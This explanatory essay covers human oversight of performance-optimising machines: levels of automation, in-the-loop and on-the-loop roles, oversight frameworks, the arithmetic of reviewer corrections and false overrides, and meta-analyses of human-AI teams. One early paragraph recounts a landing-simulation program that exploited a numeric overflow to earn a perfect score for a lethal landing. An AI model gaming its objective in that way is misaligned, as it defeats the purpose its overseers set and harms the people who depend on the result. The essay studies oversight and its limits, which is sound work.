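# Human judgement and control in work with machines optimised for performance

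## What people do around a machine optimised for performance

An optimiser is a machine that outputs whatever scores best on some measure, called its objective, or whose builders have tuned its settings for a high score. Common objectives include profit, delivery time, diagnostic accuracy and user ratings. Optimisers now set prices in shops, plan packing in warehouses, flag suspicious scans in hospitals and write software. People still choose the objective, respond to the machine's prompts, approve or change its proposals, watch it run and answer for the result. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment), law and computer science have each examined parts of this work, often using different names for the same thing.

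A small supermarket uses a system to order its bread. Every evening the system forecasts the next day's demand, calculates the expected profit for each quantity the shop could order, and orders the quantity with the highest expected profit. Expected profit is its objective. The van holds 200 loaves and the bakery sells only full trays of ten, so the system compares only multiples of ten up to 200. Such limits are called constraints, and they rule out an option however well it would score. A standard formula weighs ordering a loaf too many against ordering one too few, and a computer can apply it to thousands of products a night. Optimisation also happens earlier, when engineers adjust the forecasting model to make its errors on past sales as small as they can.

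Expected profit and past sales are both proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the owner cares about but can differ from it. The owner wants to know demand, which includes customers who leave without buying because the shelf is empty. If the last loaf sells at two o'clock, the till records no bread sales for the rest of the afternoon, however many customers came looking for some. A model fitted to those records underestimates demand, so the shop orders too little and sells out early again. The model's measured error can stay low throughout because engineers check its forecasts against sales from the same tills.

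*Humans in the Loop*, by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), points out that algorithms rely on proxies for both their inputs and what counts as a good result, and that a proxy can be wrong, value-laden or even illegal. The paper retells the case of a program meant to land a simulated plane on an aircraft carrier with as little force as possible. The program found a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and registered as very small. The landing would have killed the pilot, but it received a perfect score. More computing power would not have helped, because the search worked correctly and the fault was in the scoring.

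People fill eight roles around the bread system, though in a small shop one person may fill several. The owner chooses the objective, including how much a wasted loaf matters compared with an empty shelf. According to an article on AIhub, a website about AI research, whatever looks like a system "deciding" carries out objectives, constraints and permitted actions that people selected beforehand. Staff supply judgements that the machine learns from. For example, they mark the days when the bread ran out, or label last Tuesday as a street festival day so that the model does not treat it as an ordinary Tuesday. They also decide cases that the machine hands over to them (engineers call this deferral), such as a new rye loaf with no sales history.

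A manager may have to approve each order before it goes to the bakery. She may override one, changing 120 loaves to 180 because the school next door is holding its summer fair. Or orders may go out automatically while she watches a screen, ready to stop them. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes this kind of monitoring as a job with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". An analyst at head office audits the system by comparing three months of orders with the records of waste and empty shelves. Somebody also answers for the outcome, which in this shop means explaining to the owner why forty loaves were thrown away.

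The jurist Anne Lauber-Rönsberg presented a similar list at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany (proceedings in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*). It includes having a person re-examine an output after someone has contested it, which is hardly necessary for a bread order but much more so for a ranking of job applicants or benefit claims.

The usual argument for keeping people in these roles is that people and algorithms have different strengths. Algorithms are fast, consistent and easy to copy, but prone to fail when circumstances change. People are slower and less consistent, but they can take account of the summer fair, so a shop that uses both should get the best of each. Crootof and her co-authors accept that this sometimes happens, but warn that the combination can just as easily give the worst of both, because people may slow the machine down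 or the machine may leave them no time to think. They object that lists of comparative strengths treat the person and the machine separately and miss how each affects the other. Engineers have been trying to describe the combination more exactly for about half a century.

### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known description comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), whose *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* reviewed how a person on the surface could share control of a remote vehicle and its mechanical arms with a computer. Divers were near their depth limits, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do a one-off seabed repair alone, so the practical question was how much control to give the computer. The ten levels of their scale follow in the later, widely used wording, with the bread order as the example instead of seabed work.

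| Level | The computer's part in the bread order |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the manager works out the order herself |
| 2 | Lists all the possible quantities |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one quantity |
| 5 | Sends the suggested order if the manager approves |
| 6 | Gives the manager a limited time to veto, then sends the order |
| 7 | Sends the order, then always informs her |
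| 8 | Sends the order and informs her if she asks |
| 9 | Sends the order and informs her only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Sends the order and takes no account of her |

A single level of automation is too coarse to describe a whole system. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In one shop, the tills gather the data and a model forecasts demand, but the manager picks the quantity from a shortlist. In another, a clerk counts the stock by hand and types in the totals, then the computer chooses and sends the order without asking anyone. The second shop has less automation at the first stage and far more at the third. They also wanted designers to judge a proposed level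 first by its effects on human performance, and only then by the reliability of the equipment and the consequences of errors, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, a manager who used to estimate demand and now checks estimates can make different mistakes.

Experiments support the need for the stages and show that a level alone predicts little. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that, in a task that kept changing as people worked on it, performance was significantly worse when person and system generated the options together than when either did so alone. An intermediate level of automation can therefore produce worse results than the levels on either side of it. When the system selected among the options, operators had a lighter workload and a better grasp of the situation, but the joint result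 improved only slightly. In a reply to the human factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of types and levels may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions often differ from real-life observations.

Designers have kept using such scales anyway, partly because they give engineers and regulators a shared shorthand. A familiar example is the levels of driving automation from the engineering society SAE. For AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposed five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper illustrates them with a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, keeping the request, the model and its tools constant and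 varying only the user's part. A collaborator can edit the agent's plan and take over its work at any time. A consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no means of taking over. The agent contacts an approver only when a risky step needs approval.

Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts these five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

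### In the loop and on the loop

A second vocabulary, more common in law and policy, describes a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop". Writers have used both phrases loosely. "In the loop" can cover both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the phrases by what the person's action causes. Someone is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without her contribution, and on the loop if the process produces outputs by default and she can step in to prevent, change or override them. The paper compares the first person to a gate and the second to a switch.

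Between levels 5 and 6 of the old scale, the machine goes from needing a person's approval to acting unless the person objects, though the numbering shows this as just one more step. Suppose the bread manager is ill and nobody covers for her. At level 5 the shop gets no bread, while at level 6 the order goes out, whether or not it is any good. The screen and the suggested quantity may be identical at both levels, but inattention leads to empty shelves at level 5 and uncorrected orders at level 6.

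Timing also matters for a person on the loop. Baum and Laux distinguish correction in real time, after the fact and in advance. A manager who reviews tonight's orders in a batch at closing time still corrects in real time if she can cancel each one before it reaches the bakery, because the order has not yet taken effect. If she goes through last week's orders on Monday and has the model's settings changed, she corrects after the fact and influences only future orders. If she caps orders at 150 loaves and revises the cap as she sees how the system behaves, she corrects in advance, without reviewing individual orders.

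One person can hold several of these positions towards the same machine, so calling a machine "human in the loop" is uninformative without naming the function. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm each lane change (in the loop) and may overrule a route that the car would otherwise follow (on the loop). She cannot intervene in emergency braking, which happens too fast, but she may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

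Baum and Laux's most contested conclusion from these definitions is that a person who must approve every output is not, in that capacity, overseeing the machine. Oversight means monitoring a process and correcting it from outside, but the required approver is inside the process because her approval is one of its steps. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the role and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" on every order without reading it is a required approver but not an overseer. They argue that a rule requiring human approval can therefore be satisfied without any oversight, and that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better.

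A manager who has to approve every order and reads each one with care will catch bad orders, so it seems odd to deny that she oversees anything. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, but they see a conflict because she then checks a process that she also runs, and may rely too readily on the machine's output. They suggest adding a reviewer at some distance from the daily work, or showing the approver where her decisions depart from an independent benchmark. Much of this disagreement is about what the word "oversight" means, and no experiment could settle that part. The practical benefit of separating approval from oversight is that people stop treating a count of approvals as evidence of oversight. The argument gives no reason to expect that moving people from approving each order to monitoring the process and stepping in when needed will by itself catch more errors. Baum and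 Laux note that the change may make the work harder, because a watcher must stay alert to a process she is not shaping.

Baum and Laux also consider whether the person could have formed her judgement without the machine, which neither the levels nor the loops capture. A manager who knows the neighbourhood can disagree with a forecast on her own grounds. Baum and Laux contrast an operator watching warehouse robots, who can also judge independently, with a clinician who has worked for a long time beside an early-warning system in intensive care and has come to see patients' risk as its models represent it. The clinician can still override an alert, but her grounds for doing so come partly from the system she is checking, so her agreement with it is weaker evidence that it is right.

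### Oversight as a layer around the task

If oversight comes from outside the process, someone has to organise it. Twenty researchers, including Baum and Laux, addressed this after the Dagstuhl seminar. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. Oversight is deliberate in this sense only if an organisation assigns the work to someone and trains them for it, so a shop assistant who happens to notice a strange delivery note does not count.

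The framework proposed by Gaube and colleagues has two layers. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, any people who do the job with it, and the surrounding organisation. The oversight layer contains the work of overseeing, the people assigned to it, their tools and their own organisation. Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that checks CT scans of the head for bleeding. The task layer includes the software and the radiologists or emergency doctors who read the scans with its help. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, and safety officers who watch for drift, the gradual change in a model's accuracy after it goes into use.

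They then divide the oversight layer by what each person can change. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects the machine's report on one patient before it does harm. Systemic oversight deals with patterns, as when a designer sees accuracy slipping over many patients and retrains the model. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining. In the bread shop, the manager would change tonight's order, the analyst would find that the forecasts run low on every day the shelf sells out, and an official would check that the shop keeps the waste records its contract requires. The manager could correct single orders for years without noticing the pattern in the forecasts.

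The radiologist who corrects a report may also have to sign it, which makes her both a gate in Baum and Laux's terms and an overseer in the framework's. Gaube and colleagues account for this by treating the layers as sets of roles, so that one person can appear in both. This works in principle, but a busy department may not have given her time for the second role.

At every layer, the overseer repeats the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. According to Gaube and colleagues, this works only if the relevant information is available, the overseer notices it and reads it correctly, and she can intervene in a way that suits the situation. Crootof and colleagues recount a case in which the information was not available, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. An instrument showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument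 showed whether water covered the reactor core. Staff had control of the plant but could not tell what it needed, and they took steps that uncovered the core.

Gaube and colleagues set out three aims for oversight, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, which means that a person can take over safely when the machine fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The second is error detection, which requires the person to recognise bad outputs while the machine still appears to be working, and decide whether to override them. The third is complementarity, which they call "synergy", and it means that person and machine together do better than either would alone. The person must then leave good outputs alone as well as change bad ones. A shop manager who catches several of the machine's poor orders but spoils a larger number of good ones has detected errors, yet the shop does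 worse than it would have with the machine alone.

### What the schemes leave unmeasured

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This is evidence that the template helps people find gaps in a plan before a system goes live, but the exercise did not measure whether any of the four arrangements reduced harm.

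The older schemes have the same limit. A level or a position in the loop describes who may act and when. It doesn't measure how many wrong outputs a person corrects, how many right ones she makes wrong, or how long she takes. Nor does it test the objective. For example, a manager could approve every bread order as the rules require while the till records continue to understate demand. Baum and Laux acknowledge that there is no agreed standard of "safe enough" for judging an overseer's work, a problem that better data alone will not solve. The Dagstuhl participants discussed some possible measures, including how often overseers detect and override wrong outputs and how the arrangement performs over the long term.

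A person assigned to correct a machine can have little effect on it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month field study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. An AI learning assistant discussed exercises with 159 students, and each tutor reviewed at least five of the conversations a week and commented on the assistant's behaviour. In Baum and Laux's scheme, the tutors were on the loop, because they corrected the assistant after it had acted. They found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference, even after the interface was redesigned. Their doubt was reasonable, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments first, and the assistant received only one update based on them during the study. A study of eight people on one course cannot show how common this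 is.

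## When a human check improves the result and when it worsens it

Whether a reviewer makes a machine's decisions more or less accurate depends on three numbers, which are easiest to see in a yes-or-no task. Suppose the bakery that supplies the shop has a camera system that decides whether each loaf is fit to sell. An inspector then looks at the loaf and can reverse the decision. The machine's accuracy, a, is the share of its decisions that are right. The correction rate, c, is the share of its wrong decisions that the inspector reverses. The false override rate, f, is the share of its right decisions that she reverses.

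When she has finished, the right decisions come from two groups. The camera got some right and she left them alone, which gives a(1 − f). It got others wrong and she corrected them, which gives (1 − a)c. Therefore:

final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

If the camera alone has accuracy a, and the inspector corrects a share c of its wrong decisions and spoils a share f of its right ones, her check changes accuracy by (1 − a)c − af. The check improves accuracy only if c/f is greater than a/(1 − a). If she corrects half of the wrong decisions (c = 0.5) and spoils one in twenty of the right ones (f = 0.05), her effect over 10,000 loaves depends on the camera's accuracy.

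| Camera's accuracy | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Accuracy after the check | c/f needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,500 of 3,000 | 350 of 7,000 | 81.5% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 500 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 90.5% | 9 |
| 99% | 50 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 94.55% | 99 |

The inspector is equally skilled in every row, with a c/f of 10, so she improves the results of any camera that is less than about 90.9% accurate and worsens those of any better one. An accurate camera leaves her few mistakes to correct and many right decisions to spoil. Even an inspector who corrected every mistake would lower the accuracy of a 99% accurate camera if she spoiled more than about 1% of its right decisions.

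The harm is easy to overlook. If the bakery replaced a camera that is 90% accurate with one that is 99% accurate and kept the inspector, accuracy after the check would rise from 90.5% to 94.55%. The manager would see an improvement, but she would not know that the new camera alone would have reached 99% unless she had recorded its original decisions.

The formula treats c and f as fixed, but changing the machine can change both. A better camera may leave only the mistakes that are hard to see, and people also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. The formula still holds when there are more than two possible answers, but then the checker has to find the right answer as well as notice the mistake. A manager who sees that an order of 120 loaves is too low and raises it to 150 has not corrected it if the right number was 180.

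### When one mistake costs more than another

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so a check can lower accuracy and still save money. Suppose the inspector checks 10,000 loaves that the camera has passed, 100 of which are mouldy. A mouldy loaf that reaches a customer costs the bakery £20 in refunds and lost goodwill, and a good loaf thrown away costs £1. With the same rates as before, she stops 50 mouldy loaves, which saves £1,000, and discards 495 good ones, which costs £495. Her check lowers accuracy from 99% to 94.55% but leaves the bakery £505 better off, before her wages. If a mouldy loaf cost only £5, she would save £250 and waste £495, and the bakery would do better without her check.

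Let M be the cost of a machine's mistake that nobody corrects and S the cost of a right decision that the reviewer spoils. Ignoring wages, the check is worth having if c/f is greater than (a/(1 − a)) × (S/M). For this inspector and a 99% accurate camera, M has to be more than 9.9 times S.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in the 2024 preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, make the same argument for radiology and bail decisions, where relatively rare errors can be extremely harmful. A person may be worth including if she reduces the number of those errors, even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average. An inspector who catches half of all the camera's mistakes may catch hardly any of the dangerous ones, so an organisation that justifies a check by its worst cases has to measure the correction rate on those cases. If the inspector reviews rejected loaves as well as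 passed ones, the organisation needs separate values of c and f for each.

### Sensitivity and threshold

If a manager tells an inspector who checks a camera's decisions to be stricter so that she catches more mistakes, the inspector will reverse more of the camera's wrong decisions but also more of its right ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse this trade-off with signal detection theory, a standard account of how people or instruments distinguish a signal from noise. Here the signal is a machine error. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can detect errors, and response bias is her tendency to report one given the evidence she perceives.

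Suppose each of the camera's decisions looks more or less suspicious to the inspector. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the groups, and her threshold is how suspicious a decision must look before she reverses it. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is z(c) − z(f), where z converts a rate into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645, so the inspector's d′ is 1.645. If both groups follow normal curves of the same width, she can reach any of the rows below by moving her threshold, without getting better at telling right decisions from wrong ones.

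| Threshold | Correction rate | False override rate | Result with a 70% camera | With a 90% camera | With a 99% camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79% | 20% | 79.7% | 79.9% | 80.0% |
| Middle | 50% | 5% | 81.5% | 90.5% | 94.55% |
| High | 25% | 1% | 76.7% | 91.6% | 98.3% |

The best threshold depends on the camera. An appendix to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how to calculate it from the frequency of the signal, the detector's sensitivity, and how good or bad each outcome is. If both kinds of error are equally bad and the camera is 99% accurate, this inspector should correct only about 2% of the wrong decisions and spoil almost none of the right ones, bringing accuracy to about 99.01%. A better threshold would stop her doing harm, but however careful she was, she could add almost nothing until her sensitivity improved.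 Letting her press or cut open a doubtful loaf might improve it, because it gives her information that the camera lacks. Telling her to "be vigilant" may only move her threshold.

Langer and his co-authors' account also covers unfair outputs, but somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. Two reviewers with different standards will disagree about which outputs are errors, so the organisation must decide what counts as a correction before it can calculate either reviewer's correction rate.

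An AI's recommendations can lower the amount of evidence people require without measurably changing their accuracy, so the shift can go unnoticed. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone. Others saw an AI's recommendation, either by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. The recommendations came from GPT-4 outputs that the experimenters had calibrated to be right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But all three groups that saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than people working alone, while the fifth group did not differ significantly from people working alone.

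The threshold in this experiment applied to the task itself ("is the theme there?") and not to the machine ("is it wrong?"), so the result does not translate directly into c and f. But it shows that two designs can be equally accurate while people make a different mix of mistakes, which matters wherever one kind of mistake is more harmful. Knowing more about the task improved people's sensitivity but did not affect the threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise does not protect against the shift in threshold, though their participants were lay people and the experiment had only 20 trials. People who explored without a recommendation avoided the shift but spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

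### What experiments have found

We can't tell from the arithmetic how often real people and machines meet this threshold. In the published version of *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pool the results of 106 experiments. They searched three databases for studies from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept only experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these yielded 370 effect sizes. To compare scores as different as accuracy and quality ratings, they converted each result into Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

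On average, humans and machines together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), a small effect by the usual conventions. They did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). Both results can hold because people alone are a weaker baseline than the better of the two. A hospital that compares its doctors with and without software may see a clear improvement and never find out that the software alone would have done even better.

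The average hides large differences, and Vaccaro and colleagues traced some of them to the task and to who was better at it alone.

| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two alone (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Tasks of creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than the AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
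| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creative tasks is based on 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Results differed much more clearly by whether people or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better than the algorithm overall are also better at judging when to trust it. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI on several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the combination 69%. When it was to identify birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%.

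By the accuracy formula, a reviewer improves on a machine that is 73% accurate only if c/f exceeds 2.7. The people judging hotel reviews fell below that ratio, but the people identifying birds raised accuracy 17 percentage points above the machine's. Since the machine was wrong on 27% of cases, they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes, and more if they changed any of its right answers to wrong ones.

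It is uncertain how far these averages apply to a particular workplace. Sampling chance could not account for 97.7% of the variation between results, and the factors in the review explain only part of it. The participants included doctors, students and online crowdworkers, and some studies estimated accuracy from as few as 15 images. The review excluded tasks that neither a person nor a machine can do alone. Experimenters also chose the tasks, which may differ from those in practice. In one inventory experiment, part of the evidence on staff overrides, people added value. In more than 95% of the systems, the person had the final say after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments fixed in advance which parts of the task the person and the AI would each do, and their average gain was uncertain (g = 0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87).

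Most participants also had little chance to learn when the machine was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the same 74 studies and recorded what each allowed people to learn. The typical study had one session, no practice, about 30 trials and no feedback on the correct answers. Only ten studies included conditions with feedback. On average, the human and machine together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when people got feedback (g = 0.12, 95% interval −0.28 to 0.34), and worse when they did not (g = −0.17, −0.37 to 0.00).

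The contrast was stronger where the AI explained its outputs. Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30, and explanations without feedback with a loss of 0.31. This makes sense because an explanation can sound convincing even when the output is wrong, and feedback helps people learn which explanations to believe. However, the gain is based on 24 effect sizes, and its interval, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. No study had assigned feedback at random, so something else about the studies that offered it could account for the difference. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. They also warn that late or noisy feedback can obstruct learning. The bakery inspector would learn quickly if someone cut open the loaves she had rejected and showed her the results the same day.

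These studies mostly predate generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, preprint, October 2026) covers generative AI with almost entirely different studies and finds much the same pattern. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61). Far fewer experiments also tested the AI alone. In their 171 effect sizes, people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Removing the outlying experiments shrank this loss to −0.20.

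The difference between −0.35 and the earlier −0.23 does not prove that people have become worse partners, since the intervals overlap and the experiments differ. AI agents did nearly all the work of the newer analysis, from searching to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each of three stages, which they call a sanity check. A second AI system, checking its own samples, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no incorrect figures among the extracted results it checked. Dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results relative to the better of the two alone, which the 2024 review had not found. The researchers treat this association as exploratory because they tested many factors without correcting for their number.

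### Why good probabilities are not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that, without further information, even a careful rule for combining a person's opinion with a machine's cannot ensure a result as good as the machine's alone, even when both are as sure as they should be. They consider a yes-or-no task in which each party, human or machine, gives a probability for every case. They assume that these probabilities are calibrated, which means that of all the loaves to which the camera gives an 80% chance of being sound, exactly 80% are sound. A fixed rule then turns the probabilities into a single yes or no, for example by averaging them, taking a majority vote or following whoever is more confident.

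They call a rule reliable if, in every possible situation that meets these assumptions, it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate party. This standard is far lower than complementarity, which requires the combination to beat the most accurate party. Even so, they prove that every reliable rule follows the same party on essentially every case, unless another party is completely certain. Any rule that really combines the two will do worse than both in some situation.

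A made-up batch of 20 loaves shows how this can happen.

| Loaves | Camera's probability that the loaf is sound | Inspector's probability | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 80% | Sound |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | Mouldy |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | Mouldy |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Sound |

Suppose a camera and an inspector at a bakery each give every loaf in a batch of 20 either an 80% or a 40% chance of being sound. Both are calibrated. For instance, the camera gives 15 loaves an 80% chance, and 12 of those are sound. Alone, each gets 15 of the 20 right. On each of the six mouldy loaves, one gives 80% and the other gives 40%. A rule that follows the more confident of the two passes all six, because 80% is further from even odds than 40%, and it gets only 12 of the 20 right. Averaging the probabilities also gets 12 right. From calibration, the bakery knows how often the camera is right when it gives 80%,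 but not how often it is right when it gives 80% and the inspector gives 40%, which in this batch is never.

Records of how well the person and the machine had judged the same loaves would have solved the problem. A manager who knew that disagreements usually meant mould could reject every loaf on which they disagreed, and would get 18 of the 20 right, better than either alone. In another bakery, following the same rule might mean throwing away good bread. Peng and colleagues point to two conditions under which combining predictions is known to work. One is independence, as when many jurors are each more likely to be right than wrong and vote without influencing one another. Nobody can generally guarantee this for a person and a machine. The other is learning from data on both parties' predictions and the outcomes. Methods for handing cases from machine to person often rely on such data.

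The theorem concerns the worst case, so combining opinions may still usually work, and a rule that fails in the batch above may do well for years elsewhere. An organisation therefore needs evidence from its own cases before it can trust a rule. The one exception is a rule under which one party decides and the other overrides only when completely certain, which never does worse than the first party alone. In the accuracy formula, such a reviewer has f = 0, so any correction is a gain. But a 95% probability is not enough, and people who feel certain are sometimes wrong. "Override only obvious errors" is still a sensible instruction for an accurate machine, as long as someone checks how often reviewers override correct decisions.

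### Measuring a reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which makes it more pressing to check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to do this. An auditor can work through a checklist, such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer knows about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what it fails to flag. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. The checklist is cheaper, but an overseer who meets its requirements may still spoil more decisions than she corrects. Tests of overseers at work may need repeating whenever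 the system or the staff change.

One way to test the inspector is to plant errors. The bakery could label 50 mouldy loaves as passed by the camera and slip them into her ordinary work over a few weeks. Someone would have to remove any she misses before they reach the van. If she catches 40, her correction rate is 80%, but with only 50 loaves the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%.

The planted loaves give no information about f. To estimate it, the bakery needs loaves that the camera rightly passed, confirmed as sound by a better method than the inspector's eye. Suppose she rejects 10 of 200 such loaves. Her false override rate, f, is then 5%, with an interval of about 2.7% to 9%. Her c/f is 16, but using the ends of both intervals, it could be anywhere from about 7 to 33. This is enough to show that she improves the results of an 85% accurate camera, which requires a ratio above 5.7,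 and worsens those of a 99% accurate one, which requires more than 99. For a 95% accurate camera the ratio must exceed 19, so this test does not settle whether she helps or harms. The bakery would do best to test more sound loaves next, because they are plentiful and f is the weaker estimate. With 100 rejections out of 2,000, the interval for f would narrow to about 4.1% to 6%.

Planted errors may not resemble real ones. The person who makes them can plant only mistakes she can think of, and a reviewer is likely to think of the same ones. Many real errors survive because everyone involved lacks the same information. For example, if an order is too low because the till doesn't record customers who left without buying, it looks reasonable to a manager reading the same till records. Planted errors may also look artificial, or arrive so often that the reviewer becomes more alert than usual. All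 of this tends to make the measured correction rate too high. Reusing the machine's own past mistakes helps, but only those that somebody discovered can be reused, and they may have been easier to find.

A test should also report both the share of bad work caught and the share of good work rejected, not just an overall score. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses planted errors to study language models as overseers. It separates their sensitivity from their threshold because an overseer's accuracy can change when it distinguishes good work from bad more clearly or when it simply flags work more readily. A human reviewer's score has the same ambiguity. If an inspector catches more planted bad loaves after a training course, the bakery should check whether she is also rejecting more good ones.

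A more direct method is to run the process with and without review. The bakery could choose at random which loaves go past the inspector, let the camera's decision stand for the rest, and compare the two groups. This measures the overall effect of review on real errors, including any effect of tiredness or haste, without inventing mistakes. The bakery would need a third group that the inspector judges without the camera to test for complementarity.

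Small effects require very large trials, however. A trial needs about 215 loaves in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 81.5% at the usual significance level. To detect a rise from 90% to 90.5%, it needs about 55,000 in each. Where the stakes are too high to leave the machine's decisions unreviewed, an organisation can run the comparison on stored cases whose outcomes it already knows.

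It is often more efficient to record the machine's decision, the reviewer's decision and, once it is known, the correct answer for every case. The two decisions can then be compared on the same case, and c and f can be calculated by counting cases. The correct answer is usually the hardest of the three to obtain. The bakery can cut open a rejected loaf, but a lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid the loan.

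## When the machine decides which cases to hand to a person

The bakery inspector makes a 99% accurate camera's results worse when she checks every loaf, but she may improve them if she checks only the loaves the camera marks as doubtful. Suppose the camera marks 500 of 10,000 loaves, and these include 80 of its 100 mistakes. If the inspector again corrects half of the wrong decisions and spoils one in twenty of the right ones, she fixes 40 mistakes and makes 21 new ones. Accuracy rises to about 99.2%, whereas it falls to 94.55% when she checks every loaf.

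This is called deferral. How much it helps depends on how well the camera identifies its doubtful decisions. The inspector also has to be good enough at judging those particular loaves and have time for them.

### The reject rule

The basic rule for when a system should decline to answer comes from early work on pattern recognition, Chow's (1970) *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Declining more often reduces mistakes but leaves more cases for somebody else, and Chow's rule leaves the fewest cases for a given error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the version based on penalties, in which the system abstains whenever the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.15 for abstaining, the system answers only when its chance of error is 15% or less.

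Chow's rule puts a fixed price on abstaining, whoever deals with the case afterwards. If the case goes to a person who also makes mistakes, the machine should hand it over when

machine's chance of error > person's chance of error + cost of asking

The burden of asking includes the person's time and any delay, measured as a fraction of the harm from a mistake. Suppose the inspector misjudges 10% of loaves and the burden of asking her is 0.05, a twentieth of the harm from a mistake. The threshold is then 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A loaf on which the camera has a 0.20 chance of error goes to her, and one with a 0.12 chance stays with the camera.

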